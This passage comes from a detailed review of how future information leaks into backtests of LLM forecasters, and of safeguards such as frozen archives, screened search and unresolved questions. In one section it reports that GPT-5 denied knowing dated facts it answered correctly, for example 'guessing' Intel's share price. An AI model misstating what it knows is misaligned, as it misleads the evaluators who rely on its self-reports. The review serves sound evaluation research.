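The inflation also depends on b. If the forecast would have been 0.9 without the leak and the event happened, b is 0.01 and even a complete leak barely improves the score. Leaks inflate scores most on outcomes that surprised people, so two backtests with the same proportion of leaked questions can be inflated by very different amounts. The rule assumes that leaks move forecasts towards the truth, but a page that is wrong or misread may not.

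### A test with planted leaks

To check the methods against a known answer, Zhang and Stadie trained two copies of a Qwen3.5 model on almost the same text, including invented news articles about 988 forecasting questions. Only one copy's articles stated the outcomes, so both copies learned about the topics but just one could memorise answers.

The copy with the answers reduced its squared error by about 0.01 after one article and by 0.063 after 64. It had no advantage on questions without any article. With 64 articles, the gain was 0.010 on the easiest fifth of the questions and 0.128 on the hardest, so leakage did help most where the error without leakage was large. The rule still overestimated the gain on the hardest questions, where the model made less use of what it had read.

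The jump at the artificial training cutoff was 0.052 for the copy with the answers and 0.012 for the other. The larger jump correctly indicated a leak but overstated its size, which was only 0.024 per question on average. One reason was that 83% of the planted outcomes were "no", so the model had learned to answer "no" more often, which hurt it on later questions and widened the difference. An auditor should therefore not simply subtract such a jump from a score.

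On real models, the method clearly detected leakage in a coding benchmark. Relative to other models, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved about 9 percentage points more of the problems from just before their training cutoffs than of those from just after. On forecasting questions, four newer models showed no significant jump compared with models from other developers. But those tests could have missed jumps smaller than about 0.05 to 0.11, which is larger than many published differences between forecasting systems.

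A more sensitive comparison did find a jump for GPT-5.5, of 0.078 (95% interval 0.057 to 0.124) at its December 2025 training cutoff. The control used forecasts that related OpenAI models had submitted before the outcomes were known, so leakage could not have affected it. Only 60 of the questions came from before the cutoff, and jumps at dates with no cutoff reached 0.048, so the true effect could be considerably smaller.

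### What fails once the model can search

The theorem and both estimators assume a model without retrieval. Events after the training cutoff are then free of leakage, and they provide the fixed point from which the evaluator works. Live search removes that fixed point, and the equation becomes

m = m₀ − L(memory) − L(documents),

and the last term can be positive on both sides of the cutoff. The honest error is then unknown for the later events as well as the earlier ones.

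The jump at the cutoff also loses much of its meaning. Suppose documents move the forecast a fraction d of the way to the outcome, and memory moves it a fraction w of the remaining distance. If the honest squared error is b, the error is (1 − d)²b after the cutoff and (1 − d)²(1 − w)²b before it. The jump is

(1 − d)² × b × w(2 − w).

With b = 0.36 and both fractions equal to one half, the error is 0.0225 before the cutoff and 0.09 after it. The error therefore jumps by only 0.0675 at the cutoff, although the scores are inflated by 0.3375 before it and by 0.27 after it. Without search, the same memory would have produced a jump of 0.27, so the leaking documents reduce the evidence of leakage to a quarter of its size while making the backtest less trustworthy.

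Comparing against a second model with the same search tool doesn't help either. Its scores also contain retrieval leakage, and if both models benefit equally, the leakage cancels and the estimate reflects only memory. If the second model has no search, the estimate may count the benefit of legitimate evidence as leakage. To isolate retrieval leakage, an evaluator has to keep the model the same and change the documents, as in the second row of the invented table. Any leak remaining in the "clean" documents makes the estimate too low.

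Evaluators may test a model with search on without knowing it. Jia (2026) notes in *HindsightBench* that several newer services turn on search or other tools by default. Checks that rely on events after the training cutoff are invalid when these tools are on, so evaluators have to turn the tools off and record the setting.

The software that prepares a model's inputs can also leak later data into them. Wang tests for this by replacing all prices and headlines after a chosen day with random ones and replaying the model's recorded answers. If nothing has leaked, the model's inputs up to that day should not change. The test caught all 48 planted leaks when the chosen days were days on which the model made a decision. With fixed dates, it missed every one-day leak in the 2026 data. The method works on stored data but not on the live web, because nobody can randomise the web's future contents.

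### Asking for the outcome with only a date

Evaluators can also look for memorised outcomes by asking for them directly. Gao, Jiang and Yan (2025), in *Detecting Lookahead Bias in LLM Forecasts*, give a model a company's name, its ticker and a date, and ask whether the share closed up or down. The model may answer "up", "down" or "unknown". The recall score is the probability of the first two answers combined:

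recall = P(up) + P(down).

On 28 July 2020, Kodak announced a government loan to produce ingredients for COVID-19 drugs, and the next day its share price rose by as much as 318%. Llama-3.3-70B gave "up" a probability of 99.99% when asked only about Kodak on 29 July. A correct forecast from this model in a backtest that includes the loan announcement is therefore little evidence of its ability to read news.

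Llama's recall scores were often high for dates before its training cutoff of December 2023, averaging about 0.88 for dates in 2020. None of its scores on 7,806 questions about 2024 exceeded 0.0001. The model had evidently connected particular companies and dates with outcomes during training.

The next step is to find out whether this memory affects forecasts. Gao and colleagues had the model rate 91,357 Bloomberg headlines from 2012 to 2023 as good (+1), neutral (0) or bad (−1) for the share. They then fitted the following day's return to

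a × rating + c × recall + k × (rating × recall),

with adjustments for each company and each date. A positive k means that the ratings predict returns better where recall is high. Where recall was zero, a one-step better rating went with a return 0.14 percentage points higher. Where recall was one, the difference was 0.30 points.

That result fits memorisation, but larger price movements could also explain it. Recall was highest in 2020, when share prices moved unusually far, and the same good news may have had a larger effect. A reader with no memory of the outcomes could therefore also have shown a positive k. Rating the same headlines with a model trained only on older text would help to distinguish these explanations.

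For 2024, k was not significant, but recall was so close to zero throughout that the test could hardly have detected an effect. The ratings predicted returns better after the training cutoff than before it. A one-step better rating went with a difference of 0.44 points after the cutoff, compared with 0.21 points before it. The usual before-and-after check would therefore have shown no sign of memorisation here.

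In a second test, the model read earnings calls and predicted how much companies would invest two quarters later. Its predictions were again more accurate where recall was higher, though the evidence was weaker (t = 2.0, versus 3.6 for headlines).

A recall test can't detect retrieval leakage. A model may score zero on recall of a 2026 share price move and still copy the direction from a search result. If search is on during the recall test, the model can look up the price and will appear to remember prices from after its training cutoff.

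### Models' knowledge of their own limits

Recall tests can also estimate when a model's knowledge ends. Jia asked 15 models about market movements in each month over more than 20 years and counted how often they named a direction. Among the seven models with a stated cutoff and usable results, recall ended three to eight months before the cutoff for five, at the cutoff for one and a month after it for another. The estimate for GPT-5.5 was June 2025, six months before its stated cutoff. This makes the jump that Zhang and Stadie found at December 2025 harder to explain, unless the model's recall is better for the events in forecasting questions than for market movements.

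A model may answer a question without knowing the answer. Qian, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Don't Know What They Know*, compared models' answers about 2,226 dated economic facts with the models' claims to know those facts. The facts included inflation rates, share prices and interest-rate decisions by the US central bank. To measure knowledge, the researchers left out figures that a model could get right by repeating the previous month's value. Guessing would be right about 27% of the time on the remaining questions.

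GPT-5 answered 76% of these questions correctly but claimed to know only 38% of the facts in the full set. It got 61% right when it said it didn't know the fact. A backtest limited to events the model claims not to know would therefore contain many it does know. In one example, GPT-5 denied knowing Intel's share price at the end of January 2021, then correctly "guessed" $55.51 from four options.

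Telling GPT-5 to answer as of a past date cut the share of answers in which it claimed prior knowledge from 39% to 1%, but its accuracy only fell from 76% to 75%. In a backtest, these answers would look like unusually good forecasts.

Llama-3.3-70B, by contrast, kept claiming knowledge until early 2023, although its accuracy fell to the level of guessing after mid-2021. So its high recall scores for 2022 in the test by Gao and colleagues may partly reflect overconfidence. The two tests are not quite comparable, however, because a model may remember that a share rose on a certain day without knowing its price.

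For GPT-5, knowledge and claims both ended in the third quarter of 2024, which matches the stated training cutoff. This supports Zhang and Stadie's assumption that GPT-5 could not have memorised the later outcomes in their test. Qian and colleagues recommend measuring where each model's knowledge ends and leaving a margin between that point and the start of the test period. However, the measurement applies only to the kind of fact tested. A model that cannot recall a monthly exchange rate may still recall who won an election. None of the four large models in the study came out in 2026, so the study's percentages may not hold for current models.

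### Questions that give away their answers

A model with information about when its backtest takes place can sometimes infer an answer from the fact that the question has already settled, as with the question about Queen Elizabeth II's 100th birthday. Paleka and colleagues found that at least 10% of the questions in Tao and colleagues' 2025 dataset were trivial for this reason, and at least 3.8% in Halawi and colleagues' dataset. If a model with a Brier score of 0.20 identified all such questions and answered them perfectly, its score would improve by about 0.02 on the first dataset and 0.008 on the second. Paleka and colleagues recommend using only questions for which every possible answer could have been confirmed by the day of the test.

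Questions written after the event cause a different problem, because their wording or selection can reveal the answer. Researchers sometimes generate them from news articles, which mostly report things that happened. One question, from a dataset by Dai and colleagues, asked whether someone would find a body in a trash can on a particular block of a Detroit street in early November 2024. Nobody would have thought to ask that in October. The dataset also includes altered versions of such questions with the opposite answer, but simple classifiers could still identify the right answer more than 80% of the time. Evaluators can run such a classifier as a check. It has no forecasting skill, so any success must come from how the questions were written or chosen.

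Missing questions can also distort a test. If a company closes early in 2025, journalists stop writing about it, and a program that generates questions from news won't produce one about its revenue that autumn. A forecaster in 2024 could reasonably have faced that question, and most would have got it wrong.

### Luck and rising markets

A forecaster can also do well by luck if many questions depend on the same event. Paleka and colleagues give the example of forecasting 2025 US politics in 2023, assuming each side is equally likely to win the presidential election. A model that assumes one winner throughout has an even chance of an excellent score, while a model that allows for both can expect only a moderate one. Hundreds of these questions therefore provide little more evidence of skill than a single question about who wins the election.

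Repeating the test shows how much luck affects the results. In the trading study by Wang, two runs of the same model that differed only in their random seed ended 5.2 percentage points apart on average, compared with a gap of 8.7 points between the best and worst models of 2026.

Returns can also come from a rising market. Wang estimated how much each agent would have earned just from its exposure to the market and to common investment styles. In the median run, this accounted for 78% of the return, and none of the 91 runs had a significant return beyond it. When Wang compared each decision with the same trade in a random share from the same sector, the agents ranked at the 54th percentile on average, where 50 would mean no skill.

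## Replacing live search with frozen archives or unresolved questions

Evaluators can't tell from scores alone how much a live search inflated a backtest, so it is safer to keep the model from retrieving later documents. They can have the model search a frozen archive, a stored collection of dated documents that doesn't change. Or they can ask about events that haven't happened yet, because no document can contain their outcomes.

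### A date check on every post

Hindcast, which Ye and colleagues published in July 2026, uses posts from the discussion site Reddit. Its archive covers 20 forums from January 2024 to January 2026 and holds about 221,000 opening posts and 18 million comments, each with the exact time it was posted. Ye and colleagues chose Reddit because people there discuss events before they happen, and because a monthly copy of the site stays the same when users later edit or delete their posts.

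Every request for documents carries the reference date t_ref, and the database returns a row only if

creation time < t_ref.

The check applies to searches and to the tools that open a post, a comment, a thread or an author's history, so the model can't reach a later post by following a link. Searches have a second barrier, because the posts are stored in monthly indexes and the search skips every month after the reference date.

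Such an archive avoids the main weaknesses of a search engine's date filter, because the dates come from the site's own records and the stored text can't change. But Fonseca's definition also requires that later events not influence which documents the model receives.

The questions come from Polymarket, so each forecast can be compared with the traders' price on the reference date. If the price implies 70%, the model gives 85% and the event happens, the model's squared error is 0.0225, lower than the traders' 0.09. The published results don't include the market's scores, so they don't show whether any model beat the traders.

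### Better scores for eight of nine models

Ye and colleagues tested nine models on 216 markets, with and without the archive, and averaged the results over five runs. The reference date was the day before a market closed or 31 January 2026, whichever came first. With the archive, a model started with six queries, read the best posts, identified missing evidence and searched again, for up to three rounds.

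| Model | Brier score, no documents | Brier score, archive | Correct, no documents | Correct, archive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 0.234 | 0.179 | 64.6% | 72.8% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 0.214 | 0.184 | 70.5% | 71.1% |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.261 | 0.213 | 55.8% | 64.7% |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.245 | 0.218 | 60.1% | 65.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.250 | 0.230 | 66.1% | 60.0% |
| Ministral-8B | 0.281 | 0.242 | 52.9% | 56.8% |
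| Gemma-3-4B | 0.297 | 0.262 | 54.5% | 56.2% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.375 | 0.292 | 56.1% | 56.5% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 0.256 | 0.318 | 58.7% | 51.2% |

The archive improved the Brier score of every model except the last, but three models still did worse than a forecaster who answers 50% every time. Llama-3.1-8B got more markets wrong with the archive, but its wrong forecasts were less confident. A wrong forecast of 55% adds 0.30 to the squared error, compared with 0.90 for one of 95%. All nine models are small and old by current standards, so the results provide little evidence about how well the best systems now forecast.

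The archive's effect depended on the subject. Across eight of the models, Ye and colleagues counted the answers that the archive changed from wrong to right and subtracted those it changed from right to wrong. The net change was +16 for sports, +12 for awards and −31 for entertainment. Nearly all the entertainment markets were about whether a certain song would top the Billboard chart that week. Most songs don't, and a model without documents usually answered no. With the archive, it retrieved fans' predictions of a hit and used their enthusiasm as evidence.

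Those posts were all public before the reference date, so they were legitimate evidence, and the models misread them. A live search that returned the finished chart would have hidden this weakness.

### Markets chosen with the answer in view

Even if every post is old enough, the choice of markets can introduce hindsight. Ye and colleagues started with 3,427 markets that had settled as yes or no. They used Qwen3-32B to rate how strongly posts in the archive supported the winning side of each market, and kept only the markets labeled "strong".

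Wang, Wang and Deng (2026), in *Benchmarking Forecasting Agents on Yesterday's Tomorrows*, which introduces a competing benchmark called FABench, object that this favours questions the archive already answers. An invented example shows how much such a choice could matter. Suppose the posts point to the right outcome in 60% of markets, and a model gives 80% to whichever side they favour. Its average squared error is

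0.6 × 0.04 + 0.4 × 0.64 = 0.28,

which is worse than always answering 50%. If the evaluator keeps only the markets where the posts were right, the same model scores 0.04.

Hindcast's selection was evidently less clean than this, because the best score was 0.179. In their own searches, the models often found only weak evidence or none. It is also unclear whether a market with strong evidence for the losing side could receive the label, since the judge rated the direction and quality of the evidence separately. The judge, Qwen3-32B, also had the largest relative improvement from the archive (23%). It may be good at interpreting posts, or the selection may have favoured markets whose posts it tends to rate as strong evidence.

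This kind of selection makes retrieval look more useful than it is. It can't explain why retrieval hurt performance on entertainment questions, so that finding is more reliable than the finding that retrieval helps on average.

The researchers also balanced the outcomes, keeping 106 markets that settled as yes and 110 that settled as no. In the original pool, 83% had settled as no. A forecaster who gave every market a 17% chance would score 0.14 on that pool but 0.35 on the balanced set, so Hindcast scores aren't comparable with scores on ordinary markets.

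An archive can also contain the result before the market closes. In sports and awards, according to Ye and colleagues, a model that has found the right thread "can read the answer back". If the result was public by the reference date, the model's answer involves no leakage but isn't a forecast. A test with earlier reference dates suggests that this was rare. Qwen3-8B scored 0.216 when the date was a quarter of the way through each market's life and 0.215 when it was at the end. But the archive stops in January 2026 and most of the markets closed later, so moving the date to the end often added few posts or none.

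### Votes and rankings from after the reference date

Hindcast drops posts with a voting score below five and also drops opening posts with fewer than three comments. Posts gather votes and comments after publication, so the counts must come from a later date, which Ye and colleagues don't give.

Suppose two posts from 30 January predict different winners of an award, and each has three votes. After the jury announces the winner on 2 February, readers vote for the correct prediction. If the archived vote counts date from after the announcement, only the correct prediction passes the vote filter. Deletions could have a similar effect, because the archive excludes posts that their authors deleted before it was copied. The effect is probably small, since most votes arrive soon after a post and the median market closed 23 days after its reference date. Running the test without the vote filter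 would show whether these later votes affect the results.

Hindcast uses an embedding model from 2025 to turn each text into a list of numbers, then ranks posts by how close their numbers are to the query's. If the model learned about an event in training, that knowledge could affect how old posts are ranked. Most of these markets closed in 2026, so the model couldn't have learned their outcomes. The risk would return if someone used Hindcast on markets from 2024.

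Wang and colleagues avoid the problem by ranking documents with BM25, a word-count method similar to TF-IDF, and counting words only in documents from before the reference date.

### Stored web pages in the order of a live search

FutureSearch, the company that criticised the 2024 backtests, stores ordinary web pages. Its agents research a question while it is still open and save 10,000 to 20,000 pages, according to its *Backtesting with LLMs*. *Bench to the Future* (Wildman, Bosse and colleagues, 2025) introduced the first set of questions built this way and reported scores comparable to those from live forecasts on open questions.

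When a model later searches the stored pages, a system called RetroSearch handles the query in five steps, which FutureSearch lists:

1. It sends the query to a live Google search.
2. It looks up each result in the database of stored pages.
3. It removes any result that the database doesn't contain.
4. A small language model writes new snippets from the stored text.
5. The system returns the results in Google's format.

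A model given archived pages can't read pages or edits from after the capture. But today's search engine still chooses and orders the results, so the ranking can reflect later events. *Backtesting with LLMs* mentions the choice of results as one way date-limited Google searches leak later information.

A comparison in Liptay, Schwarz and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Strategic Reasoning in Forecasting Agents*, gives an idea of how much this matters. Their second edition of the benchmark has 1,417 questions that FutureSearch first asked in October 2025, with an average of about 10,100 stored pages each. Four models researched the questions in the archive. The same models also answered from summaries of earlier research on the live web, without searching for themselves. The table gives Brier scores (lower is better):

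| Model | Own research in the archive | Summaries of live research |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.131 | 0.153 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.143 | 0.141 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.151 | 0.156 |
| Grok 4.20 Beta | 0.165 | 0.163 |

Two of the four models did slightly worse in the archive, although all four should have done better if RetroSearch's ranking revealed much about the outcomes. Claude Opus 4.6 did much better, which could mean that it found evidence the summaries lacked or that it made more use of clues in the ranking. Liptay and colleagues favor better research as the explanation. Running the same queries with a ranking based only on the stored pages would directly test whether the original ranking helped.

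The archive also makes evaluations cheap to repeat. One forecast cost between $0.14 and $0.55, and a developer can rerun the set after every change. But the archive can't stop a model from using outcomes it memorised in training. Claude Opus 4.7, which has a training cutoff in January 2026, seemed to use information that was not available in October 2025. A frozen archive therefore needs new questions and new pages as training cutoffs get later.

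### Checking the third edition for leaks

The third edition has 2,386 questions from April and May 2026. On the yes-or-no questions, Claude Opus 5 scored 0.116 and a combination of several runs by FutureSearch's own agents scored 0.112. Claude Opus 5 has a training cutoff in May 2026, so FutureSearch checked whether it might have memorised outcomes:

- The model named none of five winners and results from May 2026, such as the winner of the Kentucky Derby.
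- Its lead over other models didn't shrink on questions asked or settled further from its training cutoff.
- It gave near-certain forecasts less often than most other models.
- In its largest wins, every source that mattered was older than the reference date.

The second check is the most convincing. Recent knowledge and memorised outcomes should both help most with events close to the training cutoff, and there was no sign of either. Five recall questions are too few to show much, because a model that remembers 45% of such events would still miss all five about 5% of the time. The check on sources wouldn't reveal a ranking influenced by hindsight, because every page in such a ranking can be old.

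FutureSearch says the stored pages were captured before each question was settled. This would keep out the outcome, but the pages could still contain news from after the reference date. The snapshots apparently date from the same weeks as the questions, so any gap between the reference date and the capture should be short.

*FutureSim* (2026) replaces live search with stored news, which it replays day by day. The model can open only articles dated on or before the simulated date. In a replay of January to March 2026, the best agent answered 25% of the questions correctly, and many agents were worse calibrated than a constant forecast.

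### Screening what a live search returns

An archive contains only the documents someone chose to store. *OracleProto* (Ma, Ruan and colleagues, 2026) keeps live search but adds three safeguards. A model may answer a question only if the model's training cutoff is no later than the reference date, which is the day before the question resolves. The search tool adds that date to every query, and the model can't change it. Another language model then reads each result and removes any that mention anything after that date or whose timing is doubtful.

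The screening model sees neither the question nor the answer. This matters because a filter that sees the answer may discard old documents that predicted it correctly. *Agentic Time Machine as an Infrastructure for Future-Event Forecasting* (2026) describes a filter that sees the answer and screens both search snippets and full pages. Wang and colleagues report that it withheld a forecast of award nominations published two days before the announcement.

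Ma and colleagues tested 27 model configurations on 300 multiple-choice and yes-or-no questions that settled between March and September 2026. Scores ranged from 57.7 to 68.7 out of 100, where guessing would earn about 34. In a separate experiment, they switched the barriers on and off for four models:

| Model | No search | Date limit and screening | Date limit only |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5 | 45.5 | 56.1 | 72.5 |
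| Kimi K2.5 | 41.5 | 58.1 | 73.2 |
| Doubao Seed 2.0 Lite | 42.2 | 60.8 | 73.4 |
| Qwen 3.5 Flash | 41.1 | 58.9 | 72.0 |

Removing the screening added 13 to 16 points, more than the gap between the best and worst of the 27 configurations. Rankings on a leaderboard that mixed screened and unscreened systems would therefore depend mostly on their search settings.

But leakage doesn't explain the whole difference, as Ma and colleagues acknowledge. The screening removed nearly 60% of all results, including harmless ones such as published schedules of future events. In one case, it wrongly discarded a page from September 2025 as later than April 2026. Some of the lost points must therefore have come from legitimate evidence.

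To see what got through, Ma and colleagues had GPT 6.1 Sol check 10,000 results that had passed the screening. It flagged 137, or 1.37%, as containing later facts. People confirmed all of these and found no leaks among 1,000 of the results it had cleared. With up to 20 results per attempt and about 40% surviving the filter, a model reads roughly eight. If leaks were independent, the probability of at least one would be

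1 − 0.9863⁸ ≈ 10%.

Not every later fact reveals an answer, so the share of forecasts affected should be lower. Some answers also became public before the recorded settlement date. For a question about a race in Monaco, a report of the race was dated on the last permitted day. Neither the date limit nor the screening was designed to catch such a report.

### An archive and a screened search on the same questions

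Wang and colleagues compared both methods on 287 questions with a reference date of 1 July 2026. Their archive held about 20 million news pages captured before that date, and old versions of Wikipedia articles. For the live web, a language model screened each page without seeing the question or the answer. They report an index from 0 to 100, which the table converts back to Brier scores:

| Model | No search | Archive only | Screened web only |
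|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 0.209 | 0.180 | 0.174 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.202 | 0.189 | 0.181 |
| Kimi K3 | 0.236 | 0.190 | 0.178 |
| Qwen3.6-35B | 0.247 | 0.245 | 0.241 |

All eight models tested did slightly better with the screened web than with the archive, by at most 0.012. That could reflect leaks, but the archive also lacked many pages from companies and regulators. Adding web search to the archive helped most on technology, health and culture, where the answer often depends on such pages. Documents from before the reference date provided most of the benefit of search, so a current model can gain a good deal from searching without any leak.

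The screening removed 16% of about 303,000 pages. When Wang and colleagues repeated it with more reasoning on 3,087 pages, they found later information in only 14 that had passed. The same model did both checks, so it could have missed the same leaks twice. All the screening cost about $1,200. The researchers wrote some of the questions knowing the outcomes, which is a flaw in the comparison.

These residual rates can't be used to rank the benchmarks because they measure different things. OracleProto's 1.37% is a share of the results that passed, FABench's 0.5% measures disagreement between two runs of a screener, and FutureSearch's checks mainly concern memory.

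### Asking before anyone knows the answer

ForecastBench and FutureX avoid temporal leakage by using questions about events whose outcomes are not yet known. According to Epoch AI, ForecastBench takes questions from prediction markets and generates others from databases of conflicts, economic series and share prices. FutureX continually adds new questions. Ma and colleagues note that its makers reject backtests because search results about past events reflect later knowledge.

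When a model is tested on unresolved questions, it can use the live web freely, because neither its training data nor a search ranking can reflect an outcome that doesn't exist yet. This holds only if the event is undecided, so the evaluator still has to exclude questions whose answers are public but not yet official.

Using unresolved questions also doesn't ensure that the forecast is the model's own work. ForecastBench shows forecasters the current price on market questions, and Good Judgment points out that GPT-4.5's forecasts correlated at 0.994 with those prices. In *The Copier Line*, Dominus (2026) analysed the results of 527 forecasters up to August 2026. Among those with enough settled market questions, 442 did worse than the price they saw, and none clearly beat it after an adjustment for the number of tests.

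The main drawback of a live test on unresolved questions is the time it takes. The median deadline in FABench was 62 days after the reference date, so a live test would have taken at least that long for half the questions. A developer also can't repeat a live test, because a later version of the model has to answer different questions. The Forecasting Research Institute's *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters* explains that the first superforecasters and the latest models on ForecastBench had no questions in common, so the institute adjusts scores for difficulty.

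Respondents quoted in Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* object that each adjustment adds uncertainty and that, with new systems entering every two weeks, one will eventually pass the human score by luck. Good Judgment's business is human forecasting, so it has a stake in the comparison, but the point about repeated attempts is sound. If each entry has a 5% chance of passing by luck, the chance that at least one of 20 independent entries does so is 64%.

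### Current live results beside backtests

The forecasting site Metaculus runs live contests between professional forecasters and bots. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, reports how far the professionals led the best bots in each season for which there was a comparison:

| Season | Professionals' lead, points per question |
|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | 11.3 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | 8.9 |
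| First quarter of 2025 | 17.7 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | 20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | 1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | 0.26 |

The latest lead is far too small to distinguish from chance (p = 0.935), although the top four individuals were all professionals. Such a small lead fits the Forecasting Research Institute's conclusion from ForecastBench that the best systems have probably caught up with superforecasters.

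In 2024, bots looked better in backtests than in live tests. Phan and colleagues announced a bot that matched the Metaculus crowd in a backtest, in the same quarter that professionals beat the best bots by 11.3 points in a live contest. These results don't contradict each other, because a team of professionals is harder to beat than a crowd, but the live contest did not support calling bots "superhuman".

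By 2026, frozen archives and unresolved questions gave roughly similar results. In the backtest by Wang and colleagues, six models came within three index points of the market price on 54 questions linked to Polymarket. FutureSearch's agent leads the company's own backtest and came second of 284 in Metaculus's live bot tournament that summer, although it was only 19th of 506 entries on ForecastBench. These results are some evidence that a backtest with a frozen archive measures real skill. A more direct test would run one system on the same questions twice, first live and then in an archive saved at the time.

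### What each safeguard stops, misses and costs

| Safeguard | Leaks it stops | Leaks it misses | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date filter on live search | Pages with a correct later date | Later edits, wrong dates, ranking with hindsight, memorised outcomes | Almost none |
| Date filter plus a model that screens pages (OracleProto, FABench) | Most later edits and wrongly dated pages | Misjudged pages, ranking with hindsight, memorised outcomes | Model calls for every page; loss of legitimate evidence |
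| Stored pages ranked by live search (Bench to the Future) | Pages and edits from after the capture | Ranking with hindsight, memorised outcomes | 10,000 to 20,000 pages per question, saved in advance |
| Frozen archive with its own ranking (Hindcast, FABench's archive) | Later documents and edits, live ranking | Questions or documents selected with hindsight, memorised outcomes | Gaps in the archive; regular updates |
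| Scheduled text with recorded issue dates | Later news and descriptions of the outcome | Memorised outcomes | No unscheduled news, so few questions about politics or markets |
| Checking and rebuilding the rationale | Later facts that the model states | Facts it uses without stating them, wrongly dated claims | About ten searches per question; some legitimate evidence |
| Questions from after the training cutoff | Memorised outcomes, if the stated cutoff is right | Everything that enters through documents | New questions for each generation of models |
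| Questions not yet resolved | All temporal leakage, if the outcome is truly open | None, though models can still copy the crowd's forecast | Weeks or months of waiting; no exact repetition |
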